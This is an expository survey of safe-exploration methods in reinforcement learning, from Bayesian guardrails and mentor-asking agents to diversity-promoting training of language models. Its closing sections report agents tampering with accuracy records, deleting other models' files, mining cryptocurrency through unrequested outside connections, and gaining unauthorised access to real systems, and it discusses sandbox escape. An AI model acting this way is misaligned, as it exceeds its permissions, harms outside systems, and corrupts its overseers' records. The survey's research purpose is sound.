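The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes a similar rule for AI systems in general. The system keeps a distribution over theories of how the world works, and it rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts that the action will cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, the system will notice. In symbols, it rejects action $a$ in context $c$ if it can find a theory $H$ for which

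$$P(H, \text{harm} \mid a, c, D) > \text{threshold},$$

where $D$ is the data so far.

This probability is the theory's plausibility multiplied by its predicted chance of harm. A theory with 2% plausibility that predicts a 90% chance of harm scores only 0.018. The score can't exceed the average prediction over all the theories, so the rule is stricter than averaging only if the designer sets a much lower threshold.

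*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter version. The method keeps a set of plausible theories, just as the cautious imitator keeps policies, and uses the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts, without discounting it. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.9. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate is never below the true risk.

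The experiment tested the rule on an agent choosing among ten options for up to 25 steps. Each of 1,024 possible theories specified the average reward for every option, and only one theory was true. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent was still learning which theory was true, so explosions counted as catastrophes during learning.

With a small $\alpha$, the rule rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule kept so few theories that the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a rule that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. Relying on the most worrying theory had no clear advantage here, unlike in the tests by Vignola and colleagues. The agent also began with the true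 theory on its list and knew what would cause an explosion, which made its job much easier than an ordinary learner's.

Even a rule with access to the true theory often let the agent die when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because the risk built up over 25 actions.

Bengio thinks the most serious failure is for the system to miss a plausible theory. A theory that wrongly predicts harm only makes the system too cautious, but a missing theory can leave it confidently wrong. Sampling more theories from the same network won't reveal the missing one, because the network gives it almost no probability. Bengio suggests searching deliberately for neglected theories and making sure the system considers published ones. Exploring hypotheses in this way harms nobody, even when the hypotheses are bad.

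*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the proposal that relies more on averaging. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The prediction approximates an average over theories, weighted by plausibility. The safety argument measures harm by the ideal average, not by what happens in the real world, and it does not establish whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards.

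### Rival guesses and alternative solutions

When two models of the environment predict different outcomes, they can't both be right, so their disagreement shows that the agent is missing information. Disagreement between policies is a less reliable warning, because both policies may work. For example, one policy might always pass an obstacle on the left and another always on the right. Under the cautious imitator's rule, each direction would get a probability of zero, and the agent would ask for help even though it already knew two ways around the obstacle. SMERL and DOMiNO reward policies for differing, which makes disagreement among their policies even less reliable as a warning. The imitator's own policies don't have this problem, because they are competing guesses about what one mentor does.

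An agent that learns a distribution over a mentor's policies doesn't need a definition of harm or a model of what its actions lead to. It picks up the mentor's caution, but also the limits of the mentor's skill. With a distribution over world models, an agent can judge a policy safe before anyone has tried it, but someone has to define harm, and the models have to predict it far enough ahead. In CoinRun, a world model could warn of danger before the jump if it correctly predicted where the character would land.

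The two kinds of variety can also work together. The theorem by Vignola and colleagues covers every policy that passes in all the sampled models, not only the one the agent runs. An agent could therefore explore with any number of different policies that passed, and the same $2\delta$ would cover all of them in every episode. In Diverse Exploration, by contrast, the chance of approving a bad policy can grow with every round of testing.

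## Can any agent avoid a danger it knows nothing about?

Checking a policy against many world models can reveal a danger only if at least one of the models contains it. If none does, no other use of the same data will reveal it either.

### Two worlds with one history

Suppose the grid has one square that no policy has ever entered. In one world, the square is a hole with no way out. In the other, it is a shortcut to a reward far larger than the goal's. The worlds are otherwise identical, so they produce the agent's data $D$ with the same probability, and Bayes' rule gives

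$$\frac{P(\text{hole}\mid D)}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{hole})}{P(\text{shortcut})} .$$

The data leave the odds where they were before the agent started learning.

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent ever enters the square. The agent has the same data in both worlds, so $x$ is the same in both. If the square is a hole, the agent dies with probability $x$. If it is a shortcut, the agent misses it with probability $1-x$. These two probabilities add up to 1, so every agent fails with probability at least $1/2$ in at least one of the worlds.

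Learning many policies doesn't solve this problem, because the data are the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same set of policies in both. If some of the policies enter the square, rotating among them raises $x$, and if none does, $x$ is zero. Either way, $x$ can't be high in one world and low in the other. An alarm based on disagreement among an ensemble's networks has the same limit. The networks may disagree about the square, but they disagree equally in both worlds, so an agent that stays away when the alarm goes off avoids the hole but also gives up the shortcut.

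*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a version of this called the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other leads to low reward forever.

### Why an agent that tries everything is eventually destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, extended the argument from a single choice to a lifetime of exploration. They studied agents that never restart and that must eventually do well in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world $\nu$,

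$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest such value any policy could achieve from the same point. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Suppose one lever gives a reward two times in three and another gives the same reward one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse lever must fall to zero, while a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to it, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

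Both requirements compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so even an agent stuck in "Hell" can meet them.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever. It then considers any form of destruction that stays possible: a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and some fixed way of acting for $k$ steps from there destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The proof for strong optimality goes like this:

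1. Take any computable way of acting, such as walking towards the ledge for three steps, and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent acts that way in that situation only five times in its life.
2. Imagine a world that matches the real one until the sixth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate its probabilities, so the agent has to do well there too.
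3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the imagined world, it keeps missing the maximum reward by an amount that doesn't shrink. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every such attempt infinitely often, including the ones that can destroy it. Its chance of surviving $n$ separate dangerous attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero.

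The agent can escape destruction only if it loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its ability to act. The label fits less well if someone else has removed the danger, for example by putting a fence along the ledge. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only dangerous situations that keep taking up a fixed share of the agent's time.

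One of the doomed agents, the Thompson sampling agent, closely resembles the many-policies proposal because it explores by following whole policies. It keeps a distribution over possible worlds, draws one, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again. It never permanently stops testing a possibility that its data haven't ruled out, which makes it both weakly asymptotically optimal and unsafe.

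The theorem doesn't predict how soon the agent will die. It also depends on requiring the agent to perform well in every computable world, including worlds where the sixth jump off a cliff brings endless reward. An agent that rules out such worlds from the start can stop jumping.

### An agent that decides to stop exploring

A Bayesian agent can decide for itself that further exploration isn't worth the risk. It gives each possible world a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximises its expected reward.

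Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Trying the uncertain action once at the start and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, versus 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up on the action, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying it.

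Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop in this way, but its safety then depends on its prior. Suppose familiar squares are worth 0.5, and an unfamiliar square is either a shortcut worth 1 or a hole worth 0. An agent that gives the hole a 40% probability enters the square, and one that gives it 60% stays out, although both have seen the same data. Almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so a designer can't tell whether an agent is safe just from knowing that it is Bayesian.

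A larger penalty makes the agent more careful. If a hole is worth −1,000, the agent enters a square only if it thinks the probability of a hole there is below about 0.05%. It will then avoid nearly every unfamiliar square, though most may be harmless. But an agent whose prior assigns zero probability to holes will walk into one however large the penalty is.

### A judge of imagined disasters

Guaranteeing that an agent avoids catastrophes requires information that its own trials don't supply. Some methods get this information from a known safe policy. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes using a judge who can decide whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The judge can assess invented records as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted. The agent can't consult the judge while it is acting, and a single real catastrophe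 counts as failure.

Christiano assumed that some policy never produces a catastrophic record, whatever the environment does. Before each real run, the designer searches all possible environments for one in which the current agent would cause a catastrophe. If the search finds one, the designer adds the resulting record to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. If the learner is competent, the search eventually finds no such environment.

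The search is difficult because it is so large. Four possible observations at each of 20 steps already give about a trillion sequences. Christiano suggested replacing the full search with a second agent that plays the part of the environment and earns reward for causing catastrophes. The hope is that if this adversary can't make the agent fail, the real environment can't either. He wrote that this approach has serious problems and probably can't work alone.

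For the unexplored square, the search would cover both the possibility of a hole and the possibility of a shortcut. If the judge called the fall catastrophic, the agent would learn to avoid the square, and would miss the shortcut if there was one. The method's goal is therefore weaker than asymptotic optimality. The agent tries to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

It also relies on the judge to decide which environments are plausible. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment produces a disaster whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe. Christiano's judge avoids this by condemning a record only if the agent's observations were believable and it made a terrible decision. But a judge who has never heard of the danger may not find it believable.

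### A guess that is partly right

Jessica Taylor's idea in *Online Learning 2* makes do with less than a search of every environment. A learner has a fixed set of strategies, which could be whole policies, and has to choose one to deploy. Beforehand, it can test them where catastrophes do no harm, for instance in a simulator. Each strategy's score is

$$\text{reward} - \frac{\text{risk of catastrophe}}{\tau} ,$$

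where $\tau$ is the designer's tolerance for risk and may be extremely small.

If a policy fails on a single input that turns up once in a million times, the learner again needs about 3 million random tests for 95% confidence. Taylor's learner instead draws test inputs from a guess about where each policy is likely to fail. The guess needs only a grain of truth:

$$\hat q_i(x) \ge \frac{q_i(x)}{a} .$$

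If policy $i$ causes a catastrophe, $q_i(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ was responsible. The learner's guess of this probability is $\hat q_i(x)$, and the known constant $a$ limits how far the guess can fall below the true value. With $a = 100$ and only one fatal input, the guess must give that input a probability of at least 1%, and about 300 tests are enough. The learner also limits how heavily it penalises risky policies, so the number of tests it needs depends on $a$ and not on $\tau$.

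A guess that assigns zero probability to the fatal input fails the condition for every value of $a$, and the learner never tests that input. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a guess that works for every strategy. Adding more varied policies makes this harder, because a new policy may fail on inputs that are harmless to all the others.

*Online Learning 3* removes the separate testing phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. At each step, the learner either checks its chosen strategy without using it or uses it without seeing the result. The learner needs one strategy that carries no risk, along with estimates of how often to check. These estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be too high. Over $T$ steps, the number of checks and the total loss compared with the best strategy both grow like $T^{5/6}$. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000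 checks in a million steps. The bound doesn't depend on $\tau$, but only because the learner already knows from the estimates when a catastrophe is likely.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues responded to their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps one distribution over possible worlds and another over the policies its mentor might be following. The more it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee hands over control less and less often and gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

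Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee the safety of the steps it takes on its own, when a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap.

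Plaut and colleagues do bound the risk of those steps. They first show that a mentor isn't enough without further assumptions. For example, an agent might face a million situations spread evenly over a line with 1,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 4,000, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. If the agent asks 100 times, it has to guess in at least 900 sections. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of survival is about $e^{-112}$. More generally, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some worlds where its mentor never would.

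To restore a guarantee, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples, and that advice carries over between similar situations:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly old advice becomes unreliable. The algorithm works as follows:

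1. The agent gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks for help at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong answer.
2. At each step, it draws a policy according to these weights and looks up the recommended action.
3. If the mentor has recommended that action in a stored situation within a distance $r$ of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

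The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the extra risk from each mistake to $Lr$. With $L = 1$, $r = 0.001$ and 50 mistakes, the chance of catastrophe is at most 5 percentage points above the mentor's. Without the distance check, one bad draw from the agent's distribution over policies could cause a catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* generalises the proof and gives slightly different bounds. If $n$ numbers describe a situation and the class of policies has complexity $d$, then over $T$ steps

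$$\text{extra risk} \lesssim L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\,d\log T, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} ,$$

where the bound on questions leaves out factors for the policy class and the spread of situations. With these factors set to 1, an agent with $n = 1$ asks on about 3% of a million steps. With $n = 10$, it asks on about 53%, and it would need $10^{22}$ steps to get down to 10%.

The agent never observes the risks, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The bound therefore holds for every definition of danger that satisfies the similarity assumption. The paper uses this to prove that the agent also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run, even though it never restarts and some mistakes are permanent.

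Like CoLSAFE-MDP's smoothness assumption, the similarity assumption is hard to satisfy near a ledge, but here the agent can ask its mentor about each square instead of getting stuck. The proof also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, and the paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) covers agents that have no mentor but can safely abstain. It proves that some exploration problems remain impossible, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average loss per step approaches zero when the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

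### What a distribution over policies can carry

Demonstrations can inform a distribution over policies. If a mentor walks past a door a hundred times without opening it, the policies that match the mentor's behaviour give opening it a low probability. An agent that imitates those policies will usually leave the door closed, even if it doesn't know what is behind it.

Designers can also give more weight to policies that have run for a long time without a disaster. If a policy destroys one robot in a fleet, they can remove that policy from the others. A lone agent that can't restart can't learn from its own destruction. Its record contains only survivals, which provide little evidence about actions it hasn't taken.

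A distribution over policies doesn't record why an action is missing. A mentor who knows that a door opens onto a lift shaft and one who has never wondered what is behind it may leave identical demonstrations. An imitator can avoid the door without knowing why, but an agent looking for a better route needs a model of consequences, a map of hazards or someone to ask. Designers can use such information to remove dangerous policies, but the remaining policies are known to be acceptable only in the situations someone checked.

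## Does any of this carry over to language-model agents?

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions and to act as agents that run code and use websites. Several recent methods stop these models from settling on a single way of solving a problem. These methods improve exploration in mathematics, programming and simple games, but the experiments don't measure whether variety prevents harmful actions during training.

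### How a language model explores

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. An agent's trajectory also includes the commands it runs and their results.

A language model is a stochastic policy because it samples a new token at every step. But it can also behave like a distribution over policies, since its early choices affect later ones. If a solution to a geometry problem starts by setting up coordinates, the rest will probably use coordinates too.

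During training, the model explores by attempting the same problem several times. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, describe how a common algorithm called GRPO does this. It samples a group of $G$ answers, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answers score about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

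This tends to reduce variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward, so the objective doesn't reward keeping both. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) give a simplified analysis in *Poly-EPO* in which the size of each update is proportional to an answer's current probability, so A gets three times the boost that B gets, and B gradually disappears. When they trained a small model on mathematics with GRPO, the number of different strategies among its correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps. With 32 attempts per problem, the original model was already starting to outperform the trained one.

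### Matching the rewards instead of maximising them

FlowRL adapts the training objective of generative flow networks to language models. It aims to give each answer $y$ to a question $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)} ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 15, controls how strongly reward matters. In the example above, with rewards of 1 and 0, the target gives method A 75%, method B 25%, and failure less than one in 10 million. The two methods keep their original 3-to-1 ratio. The actual algorithm also rescales the rewards and adjusts for the length of each answer, because answers of up to 8,000 tokens made training unstable.

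A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy on six sets of math problems, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, though PPO did better than FlowRL on two of the six. FlowRL also scored highest on three programming tests. When another language model rated the variety of the solutions, FlowRL's score was nearly double that of the next-best method.

The target distribution offers little protection if a harmful action also leads to a correct answer. Suppose one in every hundred correct solutions from the original model deletes a file that it shouldn't. If the reward depends only on the answer, those solutions score the same as other correct ones, so they remain one in a hundred. Harmful actions that lead to wrong answers become very rare, but only after the model has tried them or something similar.

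### Scoring several attempts together

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score attempts in sets, usually of four:

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\right) d(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) .$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of attempt $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the fraction of attempts that differ from one another, or 0 if all are alike. Every attempt in a set receives the same training signal, so a failed attempt can become more likely if it adds variety to a successful set.

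On the ledge grid, this could reward a fall. Suppose a successful run earns 1, a fall earns 0, and two runs count as different if they visit different squares.

| Four attempts | Average return | Variety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reach the goal by the same route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All reach the goal, using two routes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three reach the goal by different routes, and one goes over the edge | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

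The set with the fall scores highest. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because the rescaling still turns the worst return into 0.

Hamid and colleagues tested the objective on agents that follow written instructions in simulated grids of rooms. When the task was to go to a named object, their method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 73% for a basic learning algorithm and 46% for PPO. When the agents started in unfamiliar rooms, the success rates were 61%, 41% and 21%. On some other tasks, the basic algorithm with an exploration bonus did slightly better than their method. The method returns to chosen points in a run and tries again from there, so it needs an environment that the researchers can reset.

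*Poly-EPO* applies the same objective to language models. A second model sorts the answers by strategy, and $d$ is the number of different strategies divided by the size of the set. On mathematics tests, this raised by up to 20% the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts. The model also branched into different solutions earlier in its answers than a GRPO-trained model did, which suggests that it chose between whole approaches rather than only varying the details.

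Orney and colleagues deliberately encourage new strategies that haven't yet succeeded. They compare their set objective with adding a variety bonus to each answer's reward. With a bonus weight of 0.5, a failed answer can't gain probability once the model succeeds more than half the time. Under the set objective it still can, because it shares the credit for its neighbours' successes. Making a failed answer more likely is useful when the answer is a promising proof that contains a mistake, but dangerous when an agent's failures do damage.

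### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, aim for variety only among actions that might be right, whereas an entropy bonus leaves some probability on every action. The designer supplies a distribution over reward functions, and the model tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n} R(y_i)\Big] ,$$

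where the average covers both the reward function $R$ and the $n$ answers drawn from the model. Suppose one reward function accepts only answer A, another accepts only answer B, and both are equally likely. A model that always gives A scores 0.5. With two attempts, a model that picks A or B at random scores 0.75, because at least one attempt is right three times out of four. If the reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different answer, the best policy gives those answers equal probability and never gives any other.

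In one test, eight judges marked a model's answers to mathematics problems, but only six, three or one of them, depending on the setup, had the right answers. The method handled the bad judges better than standard training did. It also beat cautious methods that used the lowest of the eight marks or lowered the average mark when the judges disagreed. However, wrong answers to mathematics problems do no damage, so there was little harm for a cautious method to prevent.

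The objective counts only the best answer in each set, which suits a user who can discard the others, but an agent that carries out every action can't discard any. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 under both of two equally likely reward functions, while a risky one earns 1 under the first and −100 under the second. With sets of two, the best policy takes the risky action about 0.5% of the time, even though that action's average reward is −49.5, because the loss counts only when both actions in the set are risky. An agent that maximised average reward would never take the risky action. Vignola and colleagues use their sampled models in the opposite way, rejecting a policy if even one model predicts too high a cost.

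### Counting harm during training

The main results of all these papers are success rates and measures of variety, not counts of harmful actions. Their tasks also gave the models little opportunity to cause harm.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Half* that such counts are possible. They trained models on ordinary programming problems but added background information that might tempt a model to misbehave, such as a warning that its developers could abandon it if its results were poor. Automatic checks looked for harmful code, including code that altered records of the model's accuracy or deleted another model's files. For each scenario, they recorded whether at least one harmful action occurred during training.

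When models received only background information, with no hint about what to do, the rate ranged from 74.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 3.3% for a small model that reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke harm, so these rates don't describe normal training. The researchers also didn't compare training methods that preserve variety with methods that don't.

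### A safety limit on every policy

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does address safety during training. People judge whether a model's answers are helpful and harmless, and every policy that runs must keep its expected harmlessness above set limits. The algorithm maximises

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta) - b_i\big) ,$$

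where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $V_r$ is expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ is expected harmlessness of type $i$, and $b_i$ is the limit. The difference $V_{g_i} - b_i$ is the safety margin. As a margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the model back. Each step of training works like this:

1. The algorithm estimates the margins from people's yes-or-no judgments and subtracts an allowance for error.
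2. It creates many slightly altered versions of the model. People compare their answers with the current model's, which shows which changes make the model more helpful or less harmful.
3. It updates the model by a step small enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

The proof assumes that the designer starts with a safe model and knows how quickly changes to the parameters can affect the margins. It also assumes a known relationship between people's judgments and the true scores, and that whenever some margins are small, some change improves all of them at once. If each step's estimates are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the probability that every model and altered version stays within the limits over $T$ steps is at least $1-T\delta$.

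The language-model test used simulated judges and trained only eight parameters, which adjusted a frozen model with 3 billion parameters. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no version exceeded the limit. A competing method with a variable penalty reached 2.94, but its model exceeded the limit at 43.5% of steps.

The altered versions are a form of policy variety, and the algorithm needs them to learn. They are safe only because they stay very close to a model that has some safety margin left. The permitted size of the alterations is proportional to a constant that is at most 1/12 with one limit and about 1/100,000 with three. More varied policies could cross the limits, so variety reduces the safety margin.

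Like other policy-level guarantees, this one still allows some harmful answers. The language-model test could generate up to 460,800 answers. If a harmless answer scored 1, a harmful one scored 0 and the limit were 0.99, about 4,600 of those answers could be harmful. People judge each answer after the model produces it, which is acceptable when the only risk is that a judge reads something unpleasant, but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

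### When the simulator is not sealed

Developers mainly protect against harmful exploration by training agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes shouldn't affect anything outside. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls a sandbox non-negotiable for any web agent that can take real actions. Without one, an exploring agent might press a real delete button thousands of times overnight.

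Sandboxes can fail. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that agents sometimes crashed the systems they were running on, which can disrupt other tasks on the same machines. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious case during reinforcement learning. A firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to an agent that had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks required neither. The paper doesn't report how often agents behaved this way.

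In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Actions that would have been harmless in a sealed simulation therefore affected real systems. These incidents happened in tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, not in training, and they don't show whether diverse policies are safer. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other cases as severe.

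Training gives a model many chances to find a gap in its sandbox. Orney and colleagues' mathematics training involved about 850,000 answers. If one agent run in 100,000 found a gap, training on that scale would include about eight such runs. Rewarding unusual strategies could make such runs more common, since escaping a sandbox is unusual, but none of these studies tested this.
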